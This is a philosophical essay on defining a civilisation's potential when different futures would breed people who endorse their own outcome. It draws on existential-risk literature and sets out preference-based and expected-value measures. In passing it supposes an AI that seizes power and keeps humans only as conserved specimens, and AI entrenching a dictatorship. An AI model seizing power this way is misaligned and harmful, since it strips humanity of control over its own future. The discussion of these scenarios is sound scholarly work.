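# Can a civilisation's potential be defined when its possible futures would hold different values?

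## What a civilisation's potential means and why differing preferences make it hard to define

A civilisation's potential is what it could still become, as measured by some standard. Philosophers who study threats to humanity's survival use the word as a technical term, defining the worst possible catastrophes as those that destroy humanity's potential. Politicians and essayists use it more loosely when they talk of humanity fulfilling its promise or throwing it away. Both groups are comparing what happens with something else that could have happened, so they need some way of ranking possible futures. But the people doing the ranking were shaped by history, and a different history would have produced people who rank futures differently.

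Suppose a civilisation has three possible futures. It could stay on Earth, keep its numbers modest and let the forests grow back. It could spread through the galaxy. Or it could redesign its institutions, and in time its citizens' temperaments, until everybody is content. Most people alive at the time of the choice prefer the galaxy and find the contented society rather horrible. But in each future, people grow up to approve of the one they live in: on the quiet Earth they regard expansion as vandalism, in the galaxy they pity anyone stuck on one planet, and in the contented society they can't see why anyone would put up with either alternative. If the contented society comes about, everyone living in it will say the civilisation has fulfilled its potential, though most people alive at the time of the choice would have said it had lost it.

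### Two definitions and what they leave open

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the actual destruction of most of that potential, through extinction or otherwise. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction is one way of losing potential and Ord uses "humanity" in a broad sense.

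One visible difference is that Bostrom's definition includes the word "desirable" and Ord's does not. Bostrom's 2002 wording also lacked it. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* records that he then wrote only of an outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The addition matters because, as Kritika Maheshwari points out in the review *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, the futures open to humanity include ones full of genocide, war and mass suffering. If potential meant all open futures, extinction would be bad partly because it rules out those atrocities, which is an odd reason to call it bad. She suggests either counting only the good futures or speaking of "positive potential", but both need an account of "good". Elsewhere in his book, Ord uses "bad" for the same purpose as Bostrom's "desirable", explaining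 that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very unlikely ever to change.

Bostrom acknowledges that how serious a risk is, and whether it is a risk at all, depends on the standard of evaluation, because a risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively. One standard he mentions is a utility function, a numerical scoring that represents a particular agent's preferences. He thinks this may suit an adviser whose duty is to that agent, but for society's priorities he wants an ethically warranted scoring. He doesn't try to settle which moral theory supplies it. For simplicity, he assumes one in which the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live them.

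His four classes of existential catastrophe depend on the standard to different degrees. He defines human extinction and permanent stagnation descriptively. In extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature), and in permanent stagnation it survives but never reaches maturity. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a judgement of value. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but gets only a small part of the value it could have had, in a way that can't be corrected later. In subsequent ruination, it starts well but later ruins its prospects permanently.

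Some futures are easy to recognise as failures to fulfil a civilisation's potential. Bostrom describes a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gives two more examples: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that enslaves the world. All three are bad by nearly every standard. The forager case is slightly less clear, though, because after a few thousand years the foragers' descendants may not miss cities at all, and may think of the age of cities as a bad period that ended.

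### Bearer, open futures, standard, measure

Any definition of potential has four parts. The first is a bearer, the thing whose potential it is. Bostrom's bearer is Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever species that turns out to be; Ord's includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes. The second is a set of open futures, the courses of history that the bearer could still take. The third is a standard that ranks or scores those futures. The fourth is a way of turning the scores into a measure, such as the score of the best open future or, as Greaves prefers, an average weighted by probability.

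The parts interact, since a wider bearer brings in more candidates whose preferences might serve as the standard, but the puzzle about the contented society comes mainly from the standard. Ordinary speech confuses two competing sources for a standard, preference and value. A preference is an attitude in which somebody ranks one thing above another. Value, in the sense that moral philosophers argue about, is what makes a thing good, and on many theories a thing can have it whether or not anyone prefers it. When people talk of a society's "values", they usually mean its more settled preferences, the ones its members would defend with reasons. A standard can rest on these settled preferences or on a theory of what is good.

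People's preferences depend partly on their society's history. Germany is the best-studied case, because for four decades one people lived under two economic systems. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for each group's economic incentives. The effect was strongest among older people, who had lived longest under Communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap to close within one to two generations. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar found that a gap remained 27 years after reunification. It was narrowing ever more slowly, and people born after reunification had picked up part of the difference from their elders.

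This evidence concerns one political attitude, on which East and West Germans differed only in degree, and nobody asked East Germans to rank whole futures. It does show that a regime can shape what people want and that the effect can reach children who never lived under it. The two German populations grew more alike while sharing a state, but a civilisation that has taken one course has no population from the other course to converge with. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that the coming century might lock in values and institutions that shape civilisation's course indefinitely. If so, a difference in preferences that arose from the course a civilisation happened to take could become permanent.

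One of Bostrom's conditions for a good future is that our values and preferences are "not corrupted in the process of getting there" and, if possible, improved. But whether a change counts as corruption or improvement depends on the standard used to judge it. People on the quiet Earth and people in the galactic civilisation would each call the other's preferences corrupt.

### One person whose preferences change

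The same difficulty arises within a single life. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist (2007) describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and a career as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. He also describes a man considering marriage who will regret either choice. If he marries, he will adopt exacting ideals about marriage, find that his own falls short and wish he were single. If he stays single, he will hold less demanding ideals and wish he were married. In both cases, the person's preferences between the two lives depend on which one they choose, so we can't use those preferences to determine which life is better for them before they choose.

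Bykvist lays such cases out in a grid. Each row is a life from which the person judges, and each column is a life that she judges. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. One of his examples fits the career choice:

| | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Judged from Sweden | 6 | 8 |

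In each row, the life she is leading has the higher number. For the marriage case, he puts −2 and 0 in the top row and 8 and 6 in the bottom row, so the other life always has the higher number.

Bykvist shows that trouble can arise even when the rows agree. He starts from two principles that seem plausible. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second, which he calls Dominance, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, that life is better for her. If the top row contains 0 and −2 and the bottom row contains 8 and 6, both rows rank the first life higher, so by Dominance it is better for her. Yet she would be neutral towards the first life while leading it (0) and would favour the second while leading that (6). By the first principle, then, only the second life is good for her, and a life that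 isn't good for her can hardly be better for her than one that is. The two principles therefore conflict. Bykvist gives up Dominance and compares each life as judged by the self who leads it. Whether or not that remedy is right, how a person ranks lives and how much she likes the one she has are different pieces of information, and a standard based on preferences has to choose between them when they conflict.

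### The grid applied to a civilisation

Bykvist wrote about persons, and his grid does not fully carry over to a civilisation. He considers only worlds in which the same person exists, whereas possible civilisations share hardly any of their later members. Greaves gives the example of helping somebody across the road, which can alter which people exist a century later through small changes in who meets whom and when. A choice between Earth and the galaxy would surely do so too. The people of the quiet Earth would therefore not have been worse off in the galaxy, because they would not have existed. Bykvist's question of which life is better *for her* has no direct counterpart for a civilisation, so we have to ask which future is better, or which realises more of what the civilisation could have been.

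The person he describes also keeps the same attitudes throughout her life and has an opinion about every life on the list. Members of a population disagree with each other, so a single row for "the people of the galaxy" would have to summarise billions of views, and different ways of summarising them would give different rows. He also assumes that every attitude in the grid has passed whatever test of rationality and autonomy a theory demands, which is a large assumption to make about people whose society has designed them to be content.

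Given those simplifications, here is a table of invented scores for the three futures. Each row is a judge, and each column is a future being judged.

| Judges | A: quiet Earth | B: settled galaxy | C: society designed for contentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| A's people | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| B's people | 40 | 65 | 5 |
| C's people | 20 | 10 | 95 |

A score of 0 stands for early extinction, and every judge here rates every future above that. Gambles can give the sizes of the numbers a meaning, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses them to define quantities of value. A's people give their own future 60 and C 30, so they would be indifferent between C for certain and a coin toss between A and early extinction. People today give B 70 and A 50, so they would give up a guaranteed quiet Earth for a gamble between the galaxy and early extinction if the chance of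 getting the galaxy were better than five in seven. These gambles fix the proportions within a row, but they don't establish that a 60 from A's people expresses as much enthusiasm as a 60 from C's people would. Comparing scores across rows requires a further assumption, as it does in Bykvist's grid.

Each future is self-endorsing, meaning that its own people rank it above the alternatives. The table therefore has the same structure as the philosopher's career choice, with a third option and a row added for the people who have to choose. Even someone who accepts the dominance principle can't use it to rank these futures, because for any two of them, the people of each prefer their own. People also disagree about futures other than their own. A's people prefer contentment to a settled galaxy (30 against 20), while people today rate the settled galaxy far above contentment.

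Suppose each group measures outcomes against the highest score in its own row. People today see C as worth 10 out of 70, a loss of six-sevenths. C's people see B as worth 10 out of 95, a loss of nearly nine-tenths. If an existential catastrophe is the loss of most of a civilisation's potential, then people today would call C one, and C's people would say the same of B, the future that people today most want.

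### Whether people really disagree this much

*No Easy Eutopia* lists moral views that each find a catastrophe in today's world, on quite different grounds. On most religious views, the catastrophe is that most people follow the wrong faith or none. In conservative morality, it is sex outside marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling and drugs. In pro-life ethics, it is more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and to borders that keep people poor. Environmentalists point to climate change and the loss of species and ecosystems, while communists and many socialists point to capitalism, extreme inequality and alienated work. This range of views counts against a possible objection that invented numbers prove nothing, and that real people who knew the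 same facts would not end up so far apart.

Each view on Forethought's list holds that the world has lost a significant fraction of its potential value. None has to hold that the present world is worse than extinction, or that things have been getting worse. The list is the essay's own characterisation, not a survey of people who hold these views, and one person could hold several of them (there are plenty of religious environmentalists). But they can't all be combined. A world that satisfied the socialist might not satisfy the religious conservative, and a world with open borders and easy abortion would please some of these people and appal others. More information would settle some of these disagreements, but many would remain.

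Each of the three columns of the score table also has real supporters. The essay describes environmentalist and suffering-focused outlooks on which widespread settlement of other star systems would be a moral catastrophe, and opposing outlooks on which leaving those systems barren would waste most of what is possible. It also imagines a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters could see this future as close to ideal, while someone who also cares about knowledge and friendship could see it as the loss of almost everything.

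All of this disagreement is among people alive now, the group in the table's top row. The German findings show that institutions also pass on attitudes. Together, these two points make it quite likely that a future built by any one of these parties would raise people who mostly agreed with its founders, but nobody has measured how likely this is or how many generations it would last.

### Three myths about a child's potential

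Teachers were using the word "potential" about children long before the debate about existential risk, and they still do. In "Education and the Language of Potential", the opening chapter of *Of Human Potential* (1985), the philosopher of education Israel Scheffler describes how teachers, examiners and counsellors credit some students with a given potential and deny it to others. The book argues that this way of talking carries three myths: that a child's potential is fixed, that all of a child's potentials are in harmony, and that all of them are valuable. The comparison with a civilisation is reasonable, since Ord himself places present-day humanity in its "earliest infancy", with an adulthood ahead.

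The myth that all potential is valuable is the easiest to deal with. A child could become a mathematician or a criminal, and no sensible teacher wants to bring out both. The same goes for a civilisation. Bostrom avoids this mistake by including the word "desirable", but he then needs a standard for what is desirable.

Conflict between potentials is a harder problem. The years a child spends becoming a concert violinist cannot also be spent becoming a gymnast, yet according to the myth, an educator has only to find out what a child's potentials are and promote them. Beauvais and Higham (2016), in *A Reappraisal of Children's 'Potential'*, add that one child's fulfilment can get in the way of another's, which talk of "every child's potential" tends to hide. A civilisation with a whole galaxy to live in could avoid some of this conflict. B, for example, could keep Earth as a reserve and give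 a few star systems to anyone who wants to live as in C. But A's people may object to expansion anywhere, and a reserve on Earth would not meet that objection. Somebody would still have to choose between these futures, which is easy to forget when "humanity's potential" is in the singular.

The myth of fixity goes back to Aristotle's picture of natural kinds, on which an acorn has one proper end, the oak. It fails for a child because teaching, circumstances and her own choices all change what she can become. For a civilisation, we must first ask whether it has a proper end at all. Maheshwari reports the philosopher James Lenman's objection that human history has no evident goal, and that whether we live in humanity's childhood depends on how long humanity lasts. If it ended tomorrow, today would have been its old age. She suggests that Ord could reply that humanity does have a goal, which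 is to achieve its full potential. This would be circular as a definition of potential, since we would have to know the potential before we could know the goal.

A child also grows up among adults who already have standards, and she may one day tell her old teacher that he misjudged her. People today judge the future as the teacher judged the child, but they cannot ask future people for their opinion, as Ord remarked to Fitch. If they could, B's people would say that they had judged rightly, while A's people and C's people would say that they had judged wrongly and would disagree about the right answer.

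## Deciding whose potential it is and which futures are open

Anyone who judges a civilisation's futures has to decide who would still belong to it. Imagine that the founders of C, the society designed for contentment, redesign their descendants so much that they could no longer have children with anyone alive today. If the potential belongs only to *Homo sapiens*, humanity dies out in C, and the score of 95 that C's people give their own future comes from another species. But C's people are as much a part of the civilisation as C's founders were if the potential also belongs to whatever humans turn themselves into.

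### Which successors count as humanity

Few writers on existential risk conclude that the potential at stake belongs to the biological species. Greaves considers a definition that equates existential catastrophe with human extinction and finds two faults. First, the species will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so only an early extinction could be a catastrophe. Second, from an impartial point of view, it need not be bad if another kind of being replaces humans, provided that it has what made humans special. She takes this to be intelligence and sentience, a high capacity for experiences that make a life go well or badly. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Bostrom likewise sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". The survival of the species would also not be enough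 to avoid catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought imagines an AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value and keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" and Ord's broad "humanity" both let successors in. Ord's reason is that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best, so any new moral agents that humans create would carry on the same work. Here is how the three bearers treat some possible successors:

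| Do they belong to the bearer? | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Ord's "humanity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants who have become another species | no | yes | yes |
| Machines built by humans that respond to moral reasons | no | yes, if they count as life | yes |
| An intelligent species that evolves on Earth after humans die out | no | yes, read literally | no |
| Intelligent life from another planet | no | no | no |

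If the later species settled the galaxy, Earth-originating intelligent life would have done very well even though humanity had lost everything. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future, so his phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" seems to cover more than he meant. Convergence Analysis prefers "humanity or its descendants" for this reason. It also considers speaking of the potential for value in the universe, without saying whose potential it is, but rejects the idea because unrelated beings might create value without any help from humans. Greaves excludes such beings by identifying the value of humanity's future with whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The value of happy aliens who would exist in any case then cancels out. The score table already works this way, since its 0 stands for early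 extinction.

Whether a being belongs to the group whose potential is in question is separate from whether its life counts. One of Ord's examples of a bad future that people might choose is humans replacing themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable these are. Greaves allows that such machines might create great numbers of beings who live well, in which case the takeover need not have been a catastrophe. In the comments under Arepo's *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (2022), a reader, Fai, asks why people write "humanity" when they could write "all sentient beings". Another reader, Pablo, distinguishes the value that humans could experience from the value that they could create. Ord means the second, including value for animals. This only partly answers Fai's worry, because readers who haven't seen Ord's explanation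 will probably think of human lives.

New kinds of members matter most to the score table because each may bring a new kind of judge. Members of one species all have childhoods, need company and grow old, but their successors need not share any of this. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". It also imagines a society that gives digital beings full voting rights. They multiply faster than biological humans, so they soon hold most of the votes and eventually control most of how society is run. On moral views that give special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost. But if the digital beings are moral agents whom humans created, they are part of "humanity" in Ord's sense, and humanity has voted for what most of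 its members want.

Going back to the narrow bearer would remove those voters from the table, but it means ruling that their opinions don't count, which needs a defence. Choosing a wider bearer needs a defence too. Forethought defines extinction as the human population falling to zero without a "morally valuable successor", so somebody has to judge whether C's redesigned people are valuable enough. People today give C a 10, slightly above extinction, but a harsher judge could count C as extinction. So choosing a bearer already relies on a standard, before anyone scores the futures.

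### The best future still possible

If we judge every future by the preferences people hold now (today's standard), the quiet Earth (A) scores 50, the settled galaxy (B) 70 and the contented society (C) 10. We still need a way to turn these three scores into one measure of potential. Ord said he made "a deliberate choice not to define the precise way" in which the possible futures determine our potential (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Greaves considers three ways to do this, two of which she finds in a note to *The Precipice*.

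The simplest definition of potential is the value of the best future still possible, which in the example is B's 70. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday presumably can't become possible today. Greaves compares a fall in potential to missing a party where you would have met your soulmate. The life you would have had together is perhaps no longer open to you, and the best life still available may be worse.

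Her first objection is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. You might meet the same person on a train. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity atom for atom. This is extremely improbable but still possible, so on this definition extinction would leave humanity's potential unchanged.

Greaves argues against the obvious reply, which is to count only realistic possibilities. "Realistic" must then mean "probable enough", she says, and once probabilities matter we may as well use them properly. Her second objection shows why with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. That chance is not unrealistic in the way that a quantum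 fluctuation is, so the best possible future has hardly changed, yet the takeover still looks like an existential catastrophe.

In the example, suppose the dictatorship scores 0 and its overthrow would return the civilisation to its original prospects of 30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C. After the takeover, B's chance is half of 1%. Since B is still possible, the best case is still 70.

A cut-off would not help much. If we ignored every future with a chance below 0.4%, B would still count, at 0.5%, and the best case would be 70, but with a cut-off of 0.6% only the dictatorship would remain and the best case would be 0. The answer would also depend on how finely we divided up the futures. If we split B into ten equally likely versions of a settled galaxy, each would have a chance of 0.05% and fall below either cut-off, though the civilisation would be as likely to settle the galaxy as before.

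### Expected value

The expected value of the future is the average of the scores, weighted by each future's probability. Before the takeover it is 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 52. After the takeover it is 1% of that, or 0.52. On this measure the dictatorship destroys 99% of the civilisation's potential, which is much closer to what most people would say.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already considered a similar regime and found that Bostrom's definition gave no clear verdict when there was a slight chance of escape. They argued that it would be wrong to deny that such a takeover was an existential catastrophe, since we should try to avoid it for the same reasons. But it would be odd to call it one if humanity later escaped, because the loss would not have been permanent. They concluded that "potential isn't binary" and defined an existential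 catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If the regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, there have been two catastrophes. In the example, the first takes the expected value from 52 to 0.52, and the second takes it from 0.52 to 0. If the escape succeeds instead, the expected value returns to 52, a gain they call an existential eucatastrophe, from the Greek prefix for "good".

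Expected value also counts changes too small to be catastrophes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without the government is worth 52 when humanity survives, its expected value is 0.99 × 52, or about 51.5. With the government, the expected value is 0.95 × 52, or 49.4. The essay divides such a change into two parts, here a gain of 0.52 from the better chance of survival and a loss of 2.6 from the lower value of the future if humanity survives. A measure based only on the best case would not count the gain, because survival is possible whether its chance is 99% or 100%.

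One drawback of using averages is that it blurs the line between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. Arepo argues that if "unrecoverable" just means "unlikely to recover", there is little reason to treat the two as different categories, and that even a setback as minor as the 2008 financial crisis may carry some risk of premature extinction. Arepo adds that, on some assumptions, we might already be in an unrecoverable state.

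It is also hard to decide whose probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a probability of 1, so potential could never change. Greaves considers chances at a coarser level of description, the kind John F. Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. She sees no obvious way to choose the right level, and leans towards evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given what a particular evaluator knows at a particular time.

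Probabilities based on someone's evidence can differ a lot from the actual chances. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictator's inner circle knows this, and everybody else has good reason to hope. If their evidence supports a 40% chance of overthrow, the expected value on that evidence is 20.8, although the regime will never fall. If they discover the truth, the expected value drops to 0. Greaves would rather not call the discovery a catastrophe, so she measures an event by what it would cause and leaves out what it would merely be a sign of. Her measure still depends on someone's evidence, so it doesn't describe the civilisation alone.

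Expected value also fits oddly with the ordinary meaning of "potential". If the example civilisation settles the galaxy, it ends up with 70, and we would have to say it had exceeded its potential of 52. On this definition, a gifted child whose parents are certain to keep her out of school has very little potential, though we would naturally say she has a great deal and will waste it. Greaves is trying to define catastrophes, and the average works well for that. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to define existential catastrophe using expected value and drop the word "potential". That seems right for measuring losses, but it leaves people who want to talk about fulfilment without a word for what they mean.

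### Expected value if humanity acts well

The measure closest to the ordinary meaning is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course available to it. This allows for bad luck but not for bad behaviour. Suppose the best policy, by today's standard, would change the chances to 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C, giving an expected value of 5 + 56 + 1 = 62. The gap between 62 and 52 is the value the civilisation is likely to waste, and the gap between 70 and 62 is the loss it can't prevent.

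Greaves thinks this approach is not fruitful. Many of the scenarios that worry people, such as permanent global dictatorship, count as catastrophes precisely because humanity would not be following anything like the best policy. Assuming good conduct excludes the cases we wanted to include. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the dictator takes over because the people who could have stopped him did nothing. This lowers the expected value from 52 to about 41.7. The expected value assuming good conduct stays at 62, because he never takes over if everyone acts well.

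Her objection has less force if we measure potential after the takeover by what humanity could achieve by acting as well as possible from then on. If surveillance makes revolt hopeless and the 1% chance of escape is pure luck, even the best conduct gives only 1% of 62, so this measure also falls by 99%. But if the regime would collapse once enough people stopped obeying it, the best conduct would bring it down and restore the 62. The measure would then not fall at all, even if everybody knew that people would go on obeying for ever.

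Whether a dictatorship reduces our potential also depends on whose potential we mean. Ord describes our potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human". That includes the dictator, and humanity's best course would presumably include his resignation. Forethought points out that a permanent dictatorship could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. If his change of heart counts as something humanity could do, hardly any tyranny reduces humanity's potential. To avoid this, we would have to say who acts for humanity and whose behaviour is part of its circumstances. Maheshwari raises a related doubt in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*. Ord invites readers to think of humanity as a single agent, but a group agent needs a procedure for making decisions together, and humanity currently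 has none. She also asks whether a humanity that included AI would be a different kind of agent. If so, the best course for today's humanity might differ from the best course for its successor.

### The best feasible future

*No Easy Eutopia* offers a compromise between the best conceivable future and the average one. Forethought defines a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. In the example, B is the best feasible future, since it has a chance of one half. By today's standard, a near-best future needs a score of at least 63 and a mostly-great one needs at least 35, so A, which scores 50, is mostly great but not near-best, and C, which scores 10, is neither.

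The percentile excludes quantum miracles, and the result does not depend on how finely we divide the futures, because what matters is the total chance of doing at least that well. But recalculating it after the takeover would not solve the escape-hatch case. B would still have a 0.5% chance, far above the required one in ten thousand, so the best feasible future would still score 70. The chance of overthrow would have to fall below one in five thousand before the percentile excluded B. Forethought instead uses the percentile to grade whole futures, and it works better there. The essay also warns against reading much into the thresholds, since going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

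The yardstick depends more on the list of open futures under some standards than under others. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Earth-originating civilisation could ever affect would change it greatly for someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources. For them, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would then achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to very good use. Someone who cares little about size might give the larger civilisation a score of 72, and B would still be near-best.

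### What each measure takes from the standard

We can identify the best possible future by knowing only which one ranks highest, but to say that most of the potential has been lost, we also need to know how far apart the scores are. Forethought therefore considers only moral views that can rank any two prospects, including gambles, and whose rankings meet the usual conditions of expected utility theory. One condition is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. The view that a quiet Earth and a settled galaxy can't be compared is excluded from the score table, and no loss of expected value can be calculated for it.

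Each number also has to sum up a whole history, which may last millions of years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord does this by drawing a curve whose height, *v*(*t*), is the value of humanity at each moment. He takes the value of the future to be the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its duration. This works only if value is at least roughly a quantity and the values of different periods can be added together, which rules out, for instance, judging a future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Ord leaves the height of the curve to whatever theory of value one holds. If C's first generations hated their society and later ones loved it, someone would still have to judge how high the curve was in each period.

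All the scores so far come from people today. The next table repeats the calculations with the other judges' scores, keeping the same chances and the policy that people today consider best.

| Judges | Best case | Expected value at the original chances | Expected value under today's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People today | 70 (B) | 52 | 62 |
| A's people | 60 (A) | 34 | 25 |
| B's people | 65 (B) | 45.5 | 56.5 |
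| C's people | 95 (C) | 30 | 19.5 |

If all four groups score the dictatorship 0, they would all say that it destroys 99% of the expected value. But they disagree about what the civilisation should do with its freedom. The policy that raises the expected value from 52 to 62 for people today lowers it from 34 to 25 for A's people and from 30 to 19.5 for C's people. Only B's people would agree that humanity had acted as well as it could.

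## Judging every future by today's preferences

Under today's standard, only the top row of the score table counts, so the civilisation fulfils its potential by settling the galaxy (B), which scores 70. C's people would rank their own society highest, but their ranking matters only if people today care what they think.

A good reason to start from this row is that whoever makes the choice has to use values that somebody holds, and the people of A, B and C can't be asked. At most one of those groups will ever exist. If a government aimed for whatever C's people would like, it would be because people today had decided that C's people should get what they want.

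### Ideals that don't depend on lasting

Bykvist thinks our ideals characteristically apply even to futures in which we no longer hold them. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares, and hearing that he would be happy as a liar would hardly reassure him. He grants that, for some other preferences, it can seem pointless to aim for something that nobody will want when it arrives. A bachelor who learns that he wouldn't favour being married once he was married may well lose interest in the idea, because he wanted marriage only on condition that he would go on wanting it.

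C's score of 10 could come from either kind of preference. Someone who expects C to be boring should raise her score on learning that C's people are never bored. Someone who thinks that people should run their own lives has no reason to raise hers, because she already knows that C's people are content and objects to how C's founders made them so. If most people today are like her, C's score can stay at 10 even though everyone who lives there will love it.

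### Where the value of a preferred thing lies

Preference utilitarianism is the view that what is valuable depends on people's preferences, and that we should bring about as much value as we can. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what has this value. Suppose people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake. Rabinowicz holds that the forest's survival is then valuable because people prefer it (the object reading). Österberg holds that the value lies in people getting what they want (the satisfaction reading).

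The object reading and the satisfaction reading are easy to confuse while people still want the forest. They give different answers in a case Rabinowicz (1996) imagines in *Värde grundat på preferens*, his own short version of the debate, where nobody cares about the forest any more. If we now prefer that the forest should survive even then, its survival in that case is valuable on the object reading but worth nothing on the satisfaction reading, because it would satisfy nobody.

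Today's standard requires the object reading. On the satisfaction reading, C's founders create value by giving people new wants and then meeting them, just as they would by preserving forests for people who love forests. C would still frustrate today's preference for the galaxy, which would count against it. But C's people could have their wants met for thousands of generations, and today's frustrated preference would soon be a small part of the total. The satisfaction reading therefore leads towards the inhabitants' standard, which scores each future only by the preferences of the people who would live in it.

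Rabinowicz argues for the object reading partly by pointing out that someone who wants to understand relativity theory wants to understand it, and needn't care about having one more satisfied desire. He also finds it hard to see why getting what we want should be valuable if the things we want are all worthless. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) reply that on the object reading a world containing no preferences could be valuable, so the theory is no longer about how well anyone's life goes and isn't really utilitarian. That objection matters less for a definition of potential, since people who hope for a settled galaxy are rarely thinking only of the settlers' welfare. Bykvist challenges the object reading more directly in the thesis *Changing preferences*, arguing that judging an outcome by preferences from outside it has implausible results when preferences change, and that preference utilitarians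 should therefore adopt the satisfaction reading.

The object reading doesn't settle whose preferences count. Rabinowicz counts only those of actual people. He says that consulting everyone who might have existed would bring in too many conflicting points of view, which might cancel each other out. Preferences that nobody has don't trouble us, he suggests, just as suffering in worlds that don't exist doesn't, but he admits that favouring the actual may have no deeper justification. Van Roojen (1996) suspects it has none. Suppose we count only the preferences people would have with full information and sound reasoning. If actual and possible people then agreed, he argues, we wouldn't need to leave anyone out. If they still disagreed, nothing would favour the actual ones, and we should say that value is relative to each group.

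The theory has a further gap when applied to a civilisation. Rabinowicz contrasts actual people with merely possible ones, but future people can be actual. If C comes about, its people will be as real as anyone alive now. His argument excludes only the people of the two futures that never happen, while today's standard excludes the people of all three.

### If "today" moves with the judge

One response is to let those people judge by their own preferences when their time comes. "Today" then refers, like "here", to the time and place of whoever is judging. Because A, B and C are all self-endorsing, the people of whichever future comes about will rank it first.

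An assembly choosing between the three futures might want to know which is best. On this version, the best future is whichever one it picks. If it used probabilities instead, B would have a 50% chance of being best at the original chances, but only because B has a 50% chance of happening. If the assembly made plans that raised C's chance of happening to 90%, C would have a 90% chance of being best.

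Bykvist shows that this undermines deliberation. To find out which option is right, you must first know which one you will take. But if you already believe you will take an option, you have nothing left to deliberate about, and if you believe you won't, it is no longer a serious option for you. To fix this, he considers calling an option right if it would be at least as good as the others once chosen. No option passes this test for the man who will regret either marrying or staying single. All three options in the score table pass, so the test doesn't help the assembly choose between them.

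### If "today" means us

The other version fixes "today" to the people alive now, whatever happens later. Rabinowicz explains this with an analogy he owes to Bykvist. His umbrella is a metre long. If people had adopted a longer standard metre, they would say the umbrella was less than a metre long, but its length would be the same. Similarly, the people in C would call C "best", but B would still be the best future in our sense of the word.

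An assembly can use this version because it ranks B above A and A above C whichever of the three comes about. The drawback is that people in other futures are judged by values they don't share. Bykvist's own objections concern well-being. If we compare two lives that a child might have led, had her parents conceived her, our preferences about those lives don't determine which would have been better for her. And if we judge a person by her actual preferences, however different she might have become, we lose the flexibility that made preferences attractive as a standard.

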